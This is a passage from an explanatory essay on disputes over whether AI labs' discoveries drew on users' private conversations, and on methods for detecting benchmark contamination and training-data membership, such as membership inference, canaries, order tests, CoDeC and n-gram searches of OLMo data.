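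That doesn't make it likely that Astra learned from them. Thom and Kun had already published their method, so a model trained on mathematical papers could have learned it without seeing any private conversation. If Astra's proof builds on that method, we learn little about where Astra got it. Stronger evidence would be a proof that used one of the extensions Thom had discussed only with ChatGPT, when there was no simpler way to reach the same point.

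Thom can't remove the channel now by changing his settings. OpenAI's opt-out applies only to new conversations, so it wouldn't change what an existing model has learned.

### Mestre's research and Anthropic's enzyme system

The third dispute began on 23 September 2026, when Anthropic published *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. CRISPR, a microbial system that biologists have adapted to edit genes, contains a series of repeated DNA sequences. Anthropic's biologists had asked Claude to search a large DNA database for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA.

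Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that 950 agents searched for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes, which Anthropic then narrowed to 20. One agent had noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase in viruses. Anthropic said its scientists had given "only high-level direction". The scientists haven't yet determined what the sequences do, and outside biologists described the work as interesting but preliminary.

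A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described the same viral sequences and called it "essentially the same finding". According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), his team had studied the system for four years, and he had used Claude for three. He worried that Anthropic had trained Claude on what he had shared. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team had no access to them.

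| Leak channel | Status | On whose word |
|---|---|---|
| Mestre's conversations, through training | Closed | Anthropic alone |
| Mestre's conversations, read by the biology team | Closed | Anthropic alone |
| A patent filing from 2023, through training or search | Unknown | No statement either way |
| Web search during the run | Unknown | Anthropic describes a search of a DNA database |
| Hints from staff | Unknown | Anthropic says it gave only high-level direction, but hasn't described its exact prompts |

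Anthropic's denial directly addresses training, unlike OpenAI's first statement about Navier–Stokes, but it also depends on the company's word. The denial concerns only conversations, and the 2023 patent filing may be a public source. If the filing describes these repeats, Claude could have learned about them in pretraining even if the denial is true.

The match between the two findings is weaker evidence than it would be in mathematics. The repeats are in the viruses' DNA whether or not anyone has written about them, so two careful searches of similar data should find the same ones. The agents were also looking for something interesting, and almost any biologist would be interested in repeats that resemble CRISPR. That made a match more likely than if the agents had chosen 20 of the 3,500 enzymes at random, in which case any particular enzyme would be included only about 0.6 per cent of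 the time.

The agents' logs might help us tell whether Claude discovered the repeats or remembered them. If an agent first picked out the enzyme and then found the repeats by examining the DNA around it, independent discovery would look more likely. If it went straight to the repeats for no apparent reason, we would have more cause to suspect memory.

### The case for independent rediscovery

Researchers often make the same discovery at about the same time because they start from the same published work. In the Navier–Stokes case, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work had left one approach with a known obstacle, the irregular force. The official problem statement already included versions with a smooth force, statements C and D, and OpenAI assigned agents to all the versions. Its system therefore didn't need a leaked draft to try C and D or to know that the irregular force was the obstacle.

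OpenAI's system may have found this approach without a hint, even though few people were working on it. OpenAI told its groups to explore a variety of approaches, and a company with thousands of agents can try unpopular ideas that a mathematician might avoid when choosing one approach for the next five years.

Buckmaster and Alpöge's results with publicly available models also make independent discovery more plausible. They used Claude and, among OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol. If two people with those tools could overcome the obstacle for Euler in August, it isn't so surprising that a stronger model with far more computing power did the same for Navier–Stokes in September. OpenAI's agents also proved the Euler result without an outside force, which the pair hadn't done, so the system could clearly go beyond their drafts.

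The obstacle was still serious. Córdoba, who knew the method better than almost anyone, told Scientific American that he and Martínez-Zoroa were "a little bit in shock". The pair also had an unverified proof of blowup for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, so their drafts may have contained some of the remaining steps.

A similar coincidence may have occurred with the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. OpenAI says its models produced a proof of one part of it on 9 September. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post from October, notes that Alpöge and Ethan Sussman also claim to have proved that part, in tens of thousands of pages that nobody has checked. If both proofs are correct, this would be another sign that strong models are reaching the same results at about the same time, though a weaker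 one, because Alpöge and Sussman have been posting their work publicly and OpenAI's model may have read some of it.

Independent work could plausibly explain all three discoveries, and the published papers and the rumour seem enough to explain the Navier–Stokes one. The drafts could still have contributed. As in the example of Suzy's and Billy's rocks, a model that could have found a proof by itself may have found it sooner because of something it learned from a user.

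### What reruns could test

The easiest check would be to run a system again without internet access. For Navier–Stokes, this would do little to settle the dispute. OpenAI's agents finished two days before the pair published, so the agents could have found the drafts online only if someone had posted them earlier. A successful rerun would show that the agents didn't need to look up Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers, but the model could still have learned from those papers, or from the drafts, in training. If the rerun failed, the most likely reason would be that the agents had needed the published papers, which they were entitled to use.

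To test whether Claude could find the enzyme system without the web, Anthropic would have to block Claude's web access and keep the DNA database available. Success would show that Claude didn't need a web page, but not whether it remembered the 2023 patent filing or Mestre's conversations.

Rerunning the problem on an earlier checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, could test more directly whether the drafts were necessary. A conversation can't have influenced a checkpoint saved before the conversation took place. If a checkpoint from before the pair began their project could prove the Navier–Stokes result, the drafts were not necessary. But that checkpoint would be about a year old and much weaker than the model OpenAI used, so we would learn almost nothing if it failed. Mestre had used Claude for three years, so a checkpoint from before those conversations would have to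 come from one of the earliest Claude models.

OpenAI began training its new model on 28 August, 13 days after the pair's breakthrough, so all of that model's checkpoints are too recent for their dates alone to rule out the August drafts. OpenAI would also have to replace the model behind Codex, which staff used to combine the groups' ideas, because that model could have passed something on if it had learned from the drafts.

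The most direct test would use a model trained without any user data. If it succeeded, we would know that such data wasn't necessary, though the original model might still have used it. A failure would be harder to interpret, because conversations with users may make a model better at mathematics in general. Leaving out only the disputed conversations and keeping everything else the same would be more informative.

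None of these reruns could recreate the original conditions exactly. The people in charge now know to pursue statements C and D, and they can't forget the rumour. The agents would need a copy of the internet from before 7 September, because later copies contain the pair's results and, from soon afterwards, OpenAI's own proof.

A single rerun could also fail by chance. If the original system solved the problem in half of its attempts, a rerun with nothing removed would fail half the time, and even five reruns in a row would all fail about 3 per cent of the time. Repeating the test would cost several million dollars per run, and training a new model would add to that.

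Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published any of these reruns by early November 2026. The researchers can't run them because they don't have the weights or the training data. The law may not help them much either. Audrey Im, a law student writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, points out that copyright doesn't protect ideas, and that sharing a draft with an AI company might count as giving up its secrecy.

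OpenAI has released even less about its Yang–Mills result. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. A group of mathematicians formed to advise the company has called on it to release the details immediately. Until it does, nobody outside OpenAI and the committee can compare the proof with Alpöge and Sussman's.

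## Testing a closed model from outside

Buckmaster, Thom and Mestre couldn't inspect the companies' training data, but an outsider can still give a model a text and look for signs that the model was trained on it. Researchers call this membership inference because they are estimating whether the text was a member of the training set. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes tests on classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. The researchers could submit records and see the predictions but couldn't look inside the models. One of their datasets held hospital discharge records, where membership alone reveals that someone was a patient. Researchers usually call these tests attacks because of such privacy risks.

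Most tests of whether a text was in a language model's training data use the probability p that the model gives to each token of the text. Many start from the loss, the average of −log p over all the tokens. Training lowers the loss on the texts it uses, so an unusually low loss may be a sign that the text was among them. If a company doesn't provide these probabilities, outsiders can use only tests that work from the model's written answers.

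### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A membership test calculates a score for a text and flags it as training data if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is the loss, but a model may also have a low loss on a new text that is repetitive or full of stock phrases. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) describes four scores meant to correct for this. The first subtracts another model's loss on the same text, the second divides the loss by the text's compressed size, and the third compares the loss with the loss on slightly altered versions of the text. The fourth, Min-k%, uses only the least probable tokens.

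The true positive rate is the share of training texts that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it flags. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 texts, and the developer trained the model on 100 of them. With a true positive rate of 20 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the test flags 20 of the 100 training texts and 99 of the other 9,900. Only 20 of the 119 flags, about 17 per cent, are correct. Although the test is 20 times as likely to flag a training text as any other text, most flags are wrong because the other texts outnumber the training texts by 99 to 1.

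If the developer had trained on half of the 10,000 texts, the same test would flag 1,000 of those and 50 of the rest, so 95 per cent of the flags would be correct. The auditor of a closed model doesn't know how many of the texts were in the training data. Without a separate estimate of that number, she couldn't work out how far to trust a flag, even if she knew both error rates.

### Near-chance results on pretraining data

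Duan and colleagues tested all five scores on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion weights. Pythia's developers trained the models on the Pile, a public collection with a separate test portion, so the researchers knew which texts the models had seen. They measured success mainly by AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. For the largest model, the five scores had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56 on the Pile as a whole. None reached 0.6 on any of the seven sources the researchers examined separately except GitHub code, where the best AUC was about 0.72.

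One reason is that developers usually train on most pretraining text only about once, and each text is a tiny part of the total. The tests worked better with each additional training pass over the same data, so they might detect popular benchmarks, which may appear in the training data many times.

Another reason is that new texts share a lot of wording with old ones. In the Pile's held-out Wikipedia articles, about a third of all seven-word sequences also appeared in the training portion. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (September 2026) still lists both the diluted signal and this kind of overlap among the main obstacles.

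Duan and colleagues also changed a tiny fraction of the words in some training texts. The tests then classified the altered texts as unseen, often more confidently than texts that really were unseen. This is a serious weakness for detecting contamination, because training on reworded test items can raise scores a great deal. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had found the opposite error in machine-learning models. Tests often flagged unseen records as training data when they resembled training records. Rezaei and Liu concluded that a test may show which kind of data a model has memorised but not which exact example it saw.

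### Classifiers that never query the model

Some earlier studies had reported much better results. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) re-examined eight datasets used to evaluate membership tests. Each dataset contained texts that a model had probably trained on and others that it hadn't. Das and colleagues built "blind" classifiers, which look only at the texts and never query a model. If the two groups of texts were comparable, a blind classifier could only guess, but on all eight datasets it did better than the best published test.

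| Dataset | How the unseen texts differed | Best published test | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA (Wikipedia articles) | From 2023 or later, compared with before 2017 | 43.2% caught at 5% false positives | 94.7% |
| BookMIA (book excerpts) | From books first published in 2023 or later | AUC 0.880 | AUC 0.914 |
| Physics, mathematics and computing papers | From one month after the cutoff, compared with all earlier papers | 5.9% caught at 1% false positives | 10.6% |
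| The same kind of papers | From one month after the cutoff, compared with one month before | 2.5% caught at 1% false positives | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Translated into English by machine | 2.5% caught at 1% false positives | 8.9% |

For WikiMIA, Das and colleagues only extracted the dates mentioned in each article and checked whether the latest was before 2023. This caught 52.3 per cent of the training texts at the same false positive rate, more than the published test did. For the papers in the third row, they looked at the years of the works cited. Even papers from consecutive months differed. Those from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely to mention it as those from February.

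An evaluator who sees a high score on such a dataset can't tell how much of it comes from the model's memory, though the published tests may have detected more than dates and style. For example, in *ReCaLL*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) put unseen text before the text they were testing and measured how much worse the model's predictions got. They reported the best results yet on WikiMIA, where the blind classifier is almost perfect.

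The problem also affects models that match images with captions. In *Rethinking Membership Inference Attacks for CLIP*, Gomez (2026) found that every published test had an AUC of about 0.51 on this type of model once the seen and unseen examples came from the same distribution. Gomez devised a better test, but it requires the model's weights, which an outsider doesn't have.

### A stronger test at larger scale

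The near-chance results might have meant only that the tests were crude, so Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues tried one of the strongest known methods, the likelihood ratio attack, in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025). The attack compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of many reference models, some trained with the text and some without it. They trained more than 4,000 such models, with 10 million to 1 billion weights, on text from the public web.

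Among models trained in the usual way, with a single pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights. For the billion-weight model, the AUC was 0.553. Repetition again made detection easier. For one model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

Hayes and colleagues then checked how far an auditor could rely on the test's verdict for a single text. They trained 127 copies of one model on the same data, changing only the random seed that set the order of the texts, and ran the test on each copy. The AUC hardly varied from about 0.75. But at a false positive rate of 2 per cent, the verdicts on 18.4 per cent of the training texts were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips. Only about half of the copies tested positive for such a text, although all of them had trained on it.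 One likely reason is that texts are easier to detect if the model saw them late in training.

These models are small by today's standards, so the figures may not apply to the largest ones. An outsider testing a commercial model is still at a disadvantage, because Hayes and colleagues knew how their target model had been trained and could build reference models to match.

Auditors can gain some power by combining many texts. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that tests which fail on single passages can succeed on long documents or collections. Suppose that training on a text raises its score by a tenth of the standard deviation among texts. For single texts this gives an AUC of about 0.53, much like the results on Pythia. But if the auditor compares 1,000 suspect texts with 1,000 comparable unseen ones, the standard error of the difference between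 their averages is

√(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.045.

A difference of 0.1 is then more than two standard errors, and chance alone would produce one that large only about 1 per cent of the time. Combining texts suits benchmarks, which often have hundreds or thousands of items. But a slight difference in style between the two groups could shift the scores just as much, and combining texts would make that shift look significant too.

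### Why a flagged text isn't proof

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests wouldn't solve this problem. In their example, an author who wants to convince a judge that a company trained a model on her work has to show that the model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the company hadn't. The relevant false positive rate is therefore the probability that the test would flag her text if the company had trained the same model on everything except that text.

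To measure this rate, she would need to train and test such models. She doesn't know what else was in the training data or how the company trained the model, and she couldn't afford to repeat the training even if she did. This is the same obstacle as in the 100-task example, where the evaluator had no copy of the model without the memorised answers.

Researchers have tried three substitutes:

- They can run the test on texts published after the cutoff and count the false alarms. These texts differ in date and style, as Das and colleagues showed. The count may also be wrong for the text in question. Suppose models that never saw her text would still pass the threshold for it half the time, perhaps because it is easy to predict, while never passing it for the newer texts. She would estimate a false positive rate of zero when the real one was 50 per cent.
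- They can compare texts from just before and just after the cutoff, which reduces the differences. But this works only for texts from a narrow period, and the company may have collected that kind of text much earlier.
- An author can compare her published text with drafts that she kept private. The final version may simply be better written. Publishing it may also have influenced other pages that the model did train on.

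To illustrate the last point, Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never been trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan sites mention him often.

This objection matters less for contamination than for copyright. An author has to show that the company used her text, but an evaluator also cares about forum threads and papers that repeat a test's questions and answers. The evaluator doesn't have to satisfy a court either, so a suspicious result can be a good reason to switch to newer questions even if it isn't proof.

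### Planted strings and recited passages

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, none of which requires a model trained without the text. The clearest is a canary, a string that someone chooses at random and plants in a document before publishing it. For example, a news site could give each article a random nine-digit number. An auditor later calculates the model's loss on the true number and on the other numbers the site could have chosen, or a large sample of them, then ranks all these numbers by loss.

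If the model never saw the number, its ranking of the possible numbers is independent of the site's random choice, so the probability that the true one of N numbers lands in the first k places is at most k/N. If a test counts only a rank in the lowest 1 per cent of losses as a positive result, its false positive rate is at most 1 per cent, whatever else was in the training data. This holds only if the choice was truly random and nobody repeated the number elsewhere for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest hiding a meaningless string in the page's code, where few people would read it.

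Benchmark creators can use canaries in the same way, but they must add them before publishing. A positive result shows that the model trained on a document containing the string, but not that it memorised the answers. A negative result is even less informative, because the model may have trained on a copy that lacks the string, as some copies of Humanity's Last Exam do.

The second kind of evidence is a watermark, a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words. A program divides the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words and writes the text with slightly more green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up the same preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, auditors can detect this with few false alarms when as little as 5 per cent of the training text carries the watermark. A small fine-tuning set may contain that much watermarked text, but a benchmark makes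 up far less than 5 per cent of pretraining data.

Extraction, the third kind, means getting the model to reproduce the text itself. It is convincing if the passage is long and hard to guess and the prompt doesn't give it away. Zhang and colleagues mention 50 tokens, or two to three sentences, as a typical minimum length. The four coding problems that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out, including a typing error, easily meet this standard. A short answer such as a number or a name doesn't, because a model could arrive at it by skill or luck. Even a long match shows only that the words were in the training data in some form, since the model may have learned them from a quotation or combined overlapping fragments.

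### The order of the questions

The order of the questions in a published benchmark may act as an accidental marker. Oren, Meister and colleagues proposed a test based on this in 2023, which is summarised in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026). The auditor compares the model's loss on the questions in their published order with its loss on them in random orders. If the model has trained on the benchmark file, the loss should be lower for the published order.

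The reasoning is like that for a canary. Suppose the auditor shuffles the questions 99 times, and the model's loss is lower on the published order than on any of the shuffled ones. If the creators had put the questions in random order and the model had never seen the file, the chance of this would be 1 in 100. The auditor doesn't need a comparable model or newer questions, because the shuffled versions contain the same questions.

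The test fails if the published order is easier to predict for some other reason. The benchmark's creators may have sorted the questions by topic or difficulty, or grouped questions about the same passage together. An auditor who checks 100 combinations of models and benchmarks should also expect about one false alarm at this threshold.

A positive result suggests that a long stretch of the file was in the training data, but doesn't show which answers the model has memorised. The test can't detect a shuffled copy, or questions that reached the model one at a time, for example from separate web pages. It also requires token probabilities for long inputs, so it is hard to apply to many closed models.

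### Adding examples from the same test

Zawalski and colleagues propose a different method, Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC). Giving a model a few examples of a task before asking a question usually helps if the task is unfamiliar. If the model has already trained on the dataset, more examples from it add little and may disrupt what the model has memorised.

CoDeC measures this in four steps. The auditor first records the average log-probability of the tokens in one item. She then puts another item from the same dataset in front of it and measures the first item again. Next, she subtracts the first value from the second to get a difference Δ. After repeating this for all N items, she counts how often the extra example made the prediction worse:

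score = (number of items with Δ < 0) / N.

If the extra example lowers the model's confidence on 850 of 1,000 items, the score is 85 per cent. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80 per cent as a warning. Most unseen datasets scored below 20 per cent, but some very varied ones reached 60 per cent, so they recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for outliers.

On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC ranked almost every dataset the models had trained on above almost every unseen one, with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for the ordinary loss. But the unseen datasets, such as recent benchmarks and news, were published after the models' cutoffs. Das and colleagues' criticism therefore applies here too, because the two groups probably differed in more than whether the models had seen them.

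A fine-tuning experiment avoids this problem because it compares the same dataset before and after training. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on individual datasets, including some that were new to them, and the CoDeC score rose above 90 per cent every time. This shows that CoDeC responds to training, at least when the training is concentrated on a single dataset. A benchmark that appears once among trillions of tokens of pretraining text may leave a much weaker trace.

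CoDeC also seems to measure familiarity with a type of text more than memory of particular items. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the score was also high for MMLU questions the model hadn't seen. Similarly, the open model OLMo's scores for its training datasets rose sharply between steps 1,000 and 10,000 of about 477,000, then stayed largely stable. OLMo had completed only about 2 per cent of its training by step 10,000, so it couldn't yet have seen most of the texts in those datasets.

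Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high CoDeC score doesn't prove the dataset was in the training data, because related or synthetic data can also raise the score. They consider this sensitivity useful, since a model that depends on a test's style may do worse on other tasks. But Palavalli and colleagues don't count training on similar examples as contamination, and CoDeC can't distinguish that from training on leaked answers.

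In results published this year, Zawalski and colleagues applied CoDeC to more than 40 recent models and popular benchmarks. Most scores were well below the warning level, though a few models came close to it or scored unusually high on particular tests. The largest models generally scored very low. The researchers take this as a sign that larger models generalise more and memorise less, but it could also mean that a single extra example disrupts a large model's memory less.

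### Why a negative result doesn't clear a model

In the example of 10,000 texts, the test leaves 9,881 unflagged, and the developer trained the model on 80 of those. A negative result therefore lowers the chance that a text was in the training data only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent. If the developer had trained on half of the texts, a negative result would lower the chance only from 50 to about 45 per cent.

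A negative result would be stronger evidence if the test had a high true positive rate. To measure that rate, an auditor would need to run the test on similar models that did train on the text, in the same form and about as many times. Measuring the false positive rate requires models trained without the text. The auditor of a closed model usually has neither kind of model.

Even several negative results can't rule out contamination if all the tests share a weakness. The loss-based tests, the order test and any search for a canary might all miss a reworded copy that the model saw once, early in training. The auditor may also fail to extract a memorised passage because she used the wrong prompt, or because later training taught the model not to recite long texts. Hayes and colleagues found no link between how easily a text could be detected by membership inference and how easily it could be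 extracted.

For the disputed discoveries, even a perfect membership test might miss a leak. If a company had used Buckmaster's sessions only as a guide for writing new exercises, the test would correctly show that his drafts were not in the training data, even though an idea from the drafts might have reached the model.

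## Searching the training data when it is public

A few developers publish their models' training data, so outsiders can search it for a test item instead of inferring its presence from the model's behaviour. The best-known example is OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. The training data of one version, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, and covers both pretraining and later training. Finding out whether a model has seen an answer should be easiest with models like this.

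### Matching runs of words

Most searches look for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words or tokens, that a test item shares with a training document. A text of L words contains L − n + 1 of them. The sentence "Anita is at Bologna station" has five words, so it contains three runs of three words: "Anita is at", "is at Bologna" and "at Bologna station". The simplest rule counts the item as present if any run matches.

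A search for matching runs of n words flags ordinary phrases when n is small and misses lightly edited copies when n is large. At n = 13, the value OpenAI used for GPT-3, changing every thirteenth word of a test item leaves no run long enough to match.

Reading trillions of tokens for each query would take far too long, so a search engine called infini-gram builds an index in advance. The index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that starts there, like entries in a dictionary. All the places where a phrase occurs are therefore next to each other, and the program finds them by repeatedly halving the list. Halving 4.6 trillion entries down to one takes about 42 steps. If the phrase isn't there, the search ends where it would have been, and the entries on either side show how much of its beginning does occur.

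### What OLMoTrace shows

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses this index to compare OLMo's responses with its training data. The tool finds the longest passages in a response that also appear word for word in the training data, without running past a full stop or a line break. It then multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each passage and keeps the passages with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. For a response of 458 tokens, the average length in a speed test, it would keep 23 passages. It fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well they match the whole exchange. After about four and a half seconds, the user sees the response with these passages highlighted, next to extracts from the documents.

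In one example, OLMo correctly solves a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. OLMoTrace finds one line of the solution, a calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the data from later training. That line could come from any exercise that uses this calculation, so it doesn't show that the training data included the competition problem. It also doesn't show that OLMo needed the document containing it to do the calculation. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents OLMoTrace finds as causes of the response.

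OLMoTrace can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables and functions, where each new name breaks up a matching passage. OLMoTrace did well on extracts of 7 tokens, which rarely contained a new name. On extracts of more than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because the fragments that still matched also appeared in many other documents.

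### One test item in several forms

A leaked copy may differ from the test in many ways, which Palavalli and colleagues classify by type. Some changes affect single items, and others affect the dataset as a whole, for example when only part of it leaks or when its items end up scattered among other documents.

In one of their examples, the model has to summarise a chat. Anita writes that she is at the station in Bologna, Jenny asks about problems, and Anita replies that everything is going smoothly. The reference answer is "Anita is at Bologna station." The first four rows of the table follow their versions of this item, and the last two extend the taxonomy to it.

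| Change | What the training data contains | Would a search for 13-word runs find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | The chat and summary, among unrelated web pages | Yes |
| Masking | The summary alone | No, it has only five words |
| Noising | The chat with a different summary | Yes, because of the chat |
| Reformatting | The summary first, then the chat | Yes, because of the chat |
| Augmenting | The chat and summary with extra background | Yes, unless the additions break up the chat |
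| Noising of both parts | A paraphrase or translation of the chat and summary | No |

Palavalli and colleagues write that existing methods generally can't detect noising. That is right for a full paraphrase or a translation, but too pessimistic for their own example, where the chat keeps its wording.

### Near-duplicates in OLMo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched OLMo 3's training data for reworded test items. They call a training text a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. This includes harder problems that contain the test problem as a special case, but not easier ones. They call training on semantic duplicates soft contamination.

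They searched all the later-training data they had collected for OLMo 3 and a random 1 per cent of the pretraining data. They compared embeddings to find the texts most similar to the test items. For two programming benchmarks, they took 100 texts per test item from the most similar 0.1 per cent of each dataset. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each text was a duplicate, and Gemini 3 Pro checked those flagged as duplicates.

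Every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9 per cent of the items from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The search found none for MuSR, a set of murder mysteries. The data for reinforcement learning contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a test made up of logic puzzles. The OLMo team, which had published a ZebraLogic score, has since corrected the mistake.

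Spiesberger and colleagues describe their figures for the two programming benchmarks as lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false alarms could push the figures up. In a sample that people had labelled by hand, the first judge accepted up to 5.5 per cent of the pairs that weren't duplicates. If it made such errors independently at that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 texts would be

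1 − 0.945^100 ≈ 0.997.

The real problem is surely smaller, because the second judge must have removed many false alarms, and in the CodeForces sample the first judge made these errors only on problems that partly overlapped with the test item. The MBPP result is fairly reliable because about 40 per cent of the similar texts were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

The researchers then tried to remove the duplicates with the decontamination methods that developers had described for earlier models.

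| Method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: shared run of 50 characters | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: shared run of 13 words | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| OLMo 3: full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The OLMo team had already filtered its data, so some of the easiest copies to find had probably been removed. The percentages in the table show how poorly the filters work on what remained, but they don't mean that the filters are useless.

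### What the duplicates did to scores

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the items in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. On MuSR, accuracy rose from 66 per cent to between 86 and 88 per cent on both halves, about as much as it did after training on exact copies. On MBPP, semantic duplicates added 8.7 points on the duplicated half and 7.2 on the other. On ZebraLogic they hardly helped, and training on the most heavily rewritten puzzles lowered scores by almost 9 points.

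A further experiment used an amount of duplication that the researchers consider realistic. They put four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR murder mysteries into a set of 10,000 training examples. After ten passes through the data, OLMo 3 beat a model trained without duplicates by 16.9 points on the duplicated half of the mysteries and by 11.4 points on the other half. The amount may not be realistic for MuSR, because the researchers estimated it from MBPP and had found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

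The model can't have memorised answers to the uncopied half from these duplicates, so its gain there looks more like practice with the genre. Only the remaining 5.5 points seem to depend on the particular items. Spiesberger and colleagues argue that the practice was narrow, since accuracy on another set of detective puzzles didn't improve. But OLMo 3 scored close to chance on that set, which makes it a poor test of wider improvement. Training on MBPP duplicates did raise accuracy on another programming benchmark, HumanEval, from 55.3 to 67.0 per cent.

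### Completing text that is no longer in the data

Someone with the training data could go further, delete every copy of a text and train the model again. This would supply the run that was missing from the 100-task example, a model without the memory. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this with ordinary web pages. The experiment had four steps:

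1. They trained a model with 1.6 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens.
2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document and kept the cases in which it produced the next 25 exactly. There were about 152,000.
3. They deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the test.

The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences word for word. One came from a genealogy website that uses the same sentences on its page for each surname. With the sequence for one surname deleted, the model could still learn the sentences from the pages for other surnames and fill in the name from the prompt. The researchers searched for the origins of a few randomly chosen sequences and found near-duplicates of every one.

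They also tried a stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch of training data that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences. The new model then completed only about 1 per cent of the sequences, mostly predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. But this filter removed 31 per cent of the training data, compared with 0.05 per cent for the exact filter. A developer who used it to protect hundreds of benchmarks could lose a lot of useful text.

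Deleting a text from the training data is therefore also an ablation, and the model can still learn the text from any near-duplicates that remain. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that models produced deleted passages either by piecing them together from similar text or by continuing an obvious pattern. They found no case in which a model had composed one creatively.

The 40 per cent figure probably doesn't apply to test questions, because many of the sequences were standard wording that websites repeat with small changes. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), a similar experiment with a small OLMo 2 model, also found that much of what the model could complete was software licences and other boilerplate. A distinctive exam question usually has fewer variants, although a popular benchmark may have many.

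A dishonest developer could create such variants on purpose. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues took recent texts of about 1,000 characters and generated up to 2,000 garbled versions of each, for example by replacing many tokens with random ones. They spaced the replacements so that no version shared an n-gram of the chosen length with the original, which means a search for n-grams of that length would have found no match. After fine-tuning on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could complete one of the originals word for word.

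### Near-duplicates and ordinary study

The main advantage of a strict definition, based on identical wording, is that two auditors who search the same data will get the same result. It also avoids counting ordinary study as a leak. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, so that [1, [2, 3]] becomes [1, 2, 3]. Almost anyone who learns Python will come across this task, and a model that has seen it in training hasn't cheated. The finding that every MBPP item has a semantic duplicate may reflect how common the exercises are more than it reflects leaks.

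A loose definition is useful because a strict one can miss a test problem that the model has trained on in different words. In one CodeForces problem, Alice and Bob take turns eating cakes, and Alice may only eat a cake tastier than any she has eaten before. OLMo 3's data from later training contains the same game, worded slightly differently, with the same limits on the input. Programmers don't normally learn this game in their education, so a correct answer from a model that has trained on it is weak evidence that the model can solve new problems.

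Even this match doesn't show that the correct answer leaked. Bob is supposed to limit the number of cakes Alice eats, but the solution in the training data has him choose the moves that are best for her. An auditor who finds a question in the training data therefore still has to check whether the answer given there is correct.

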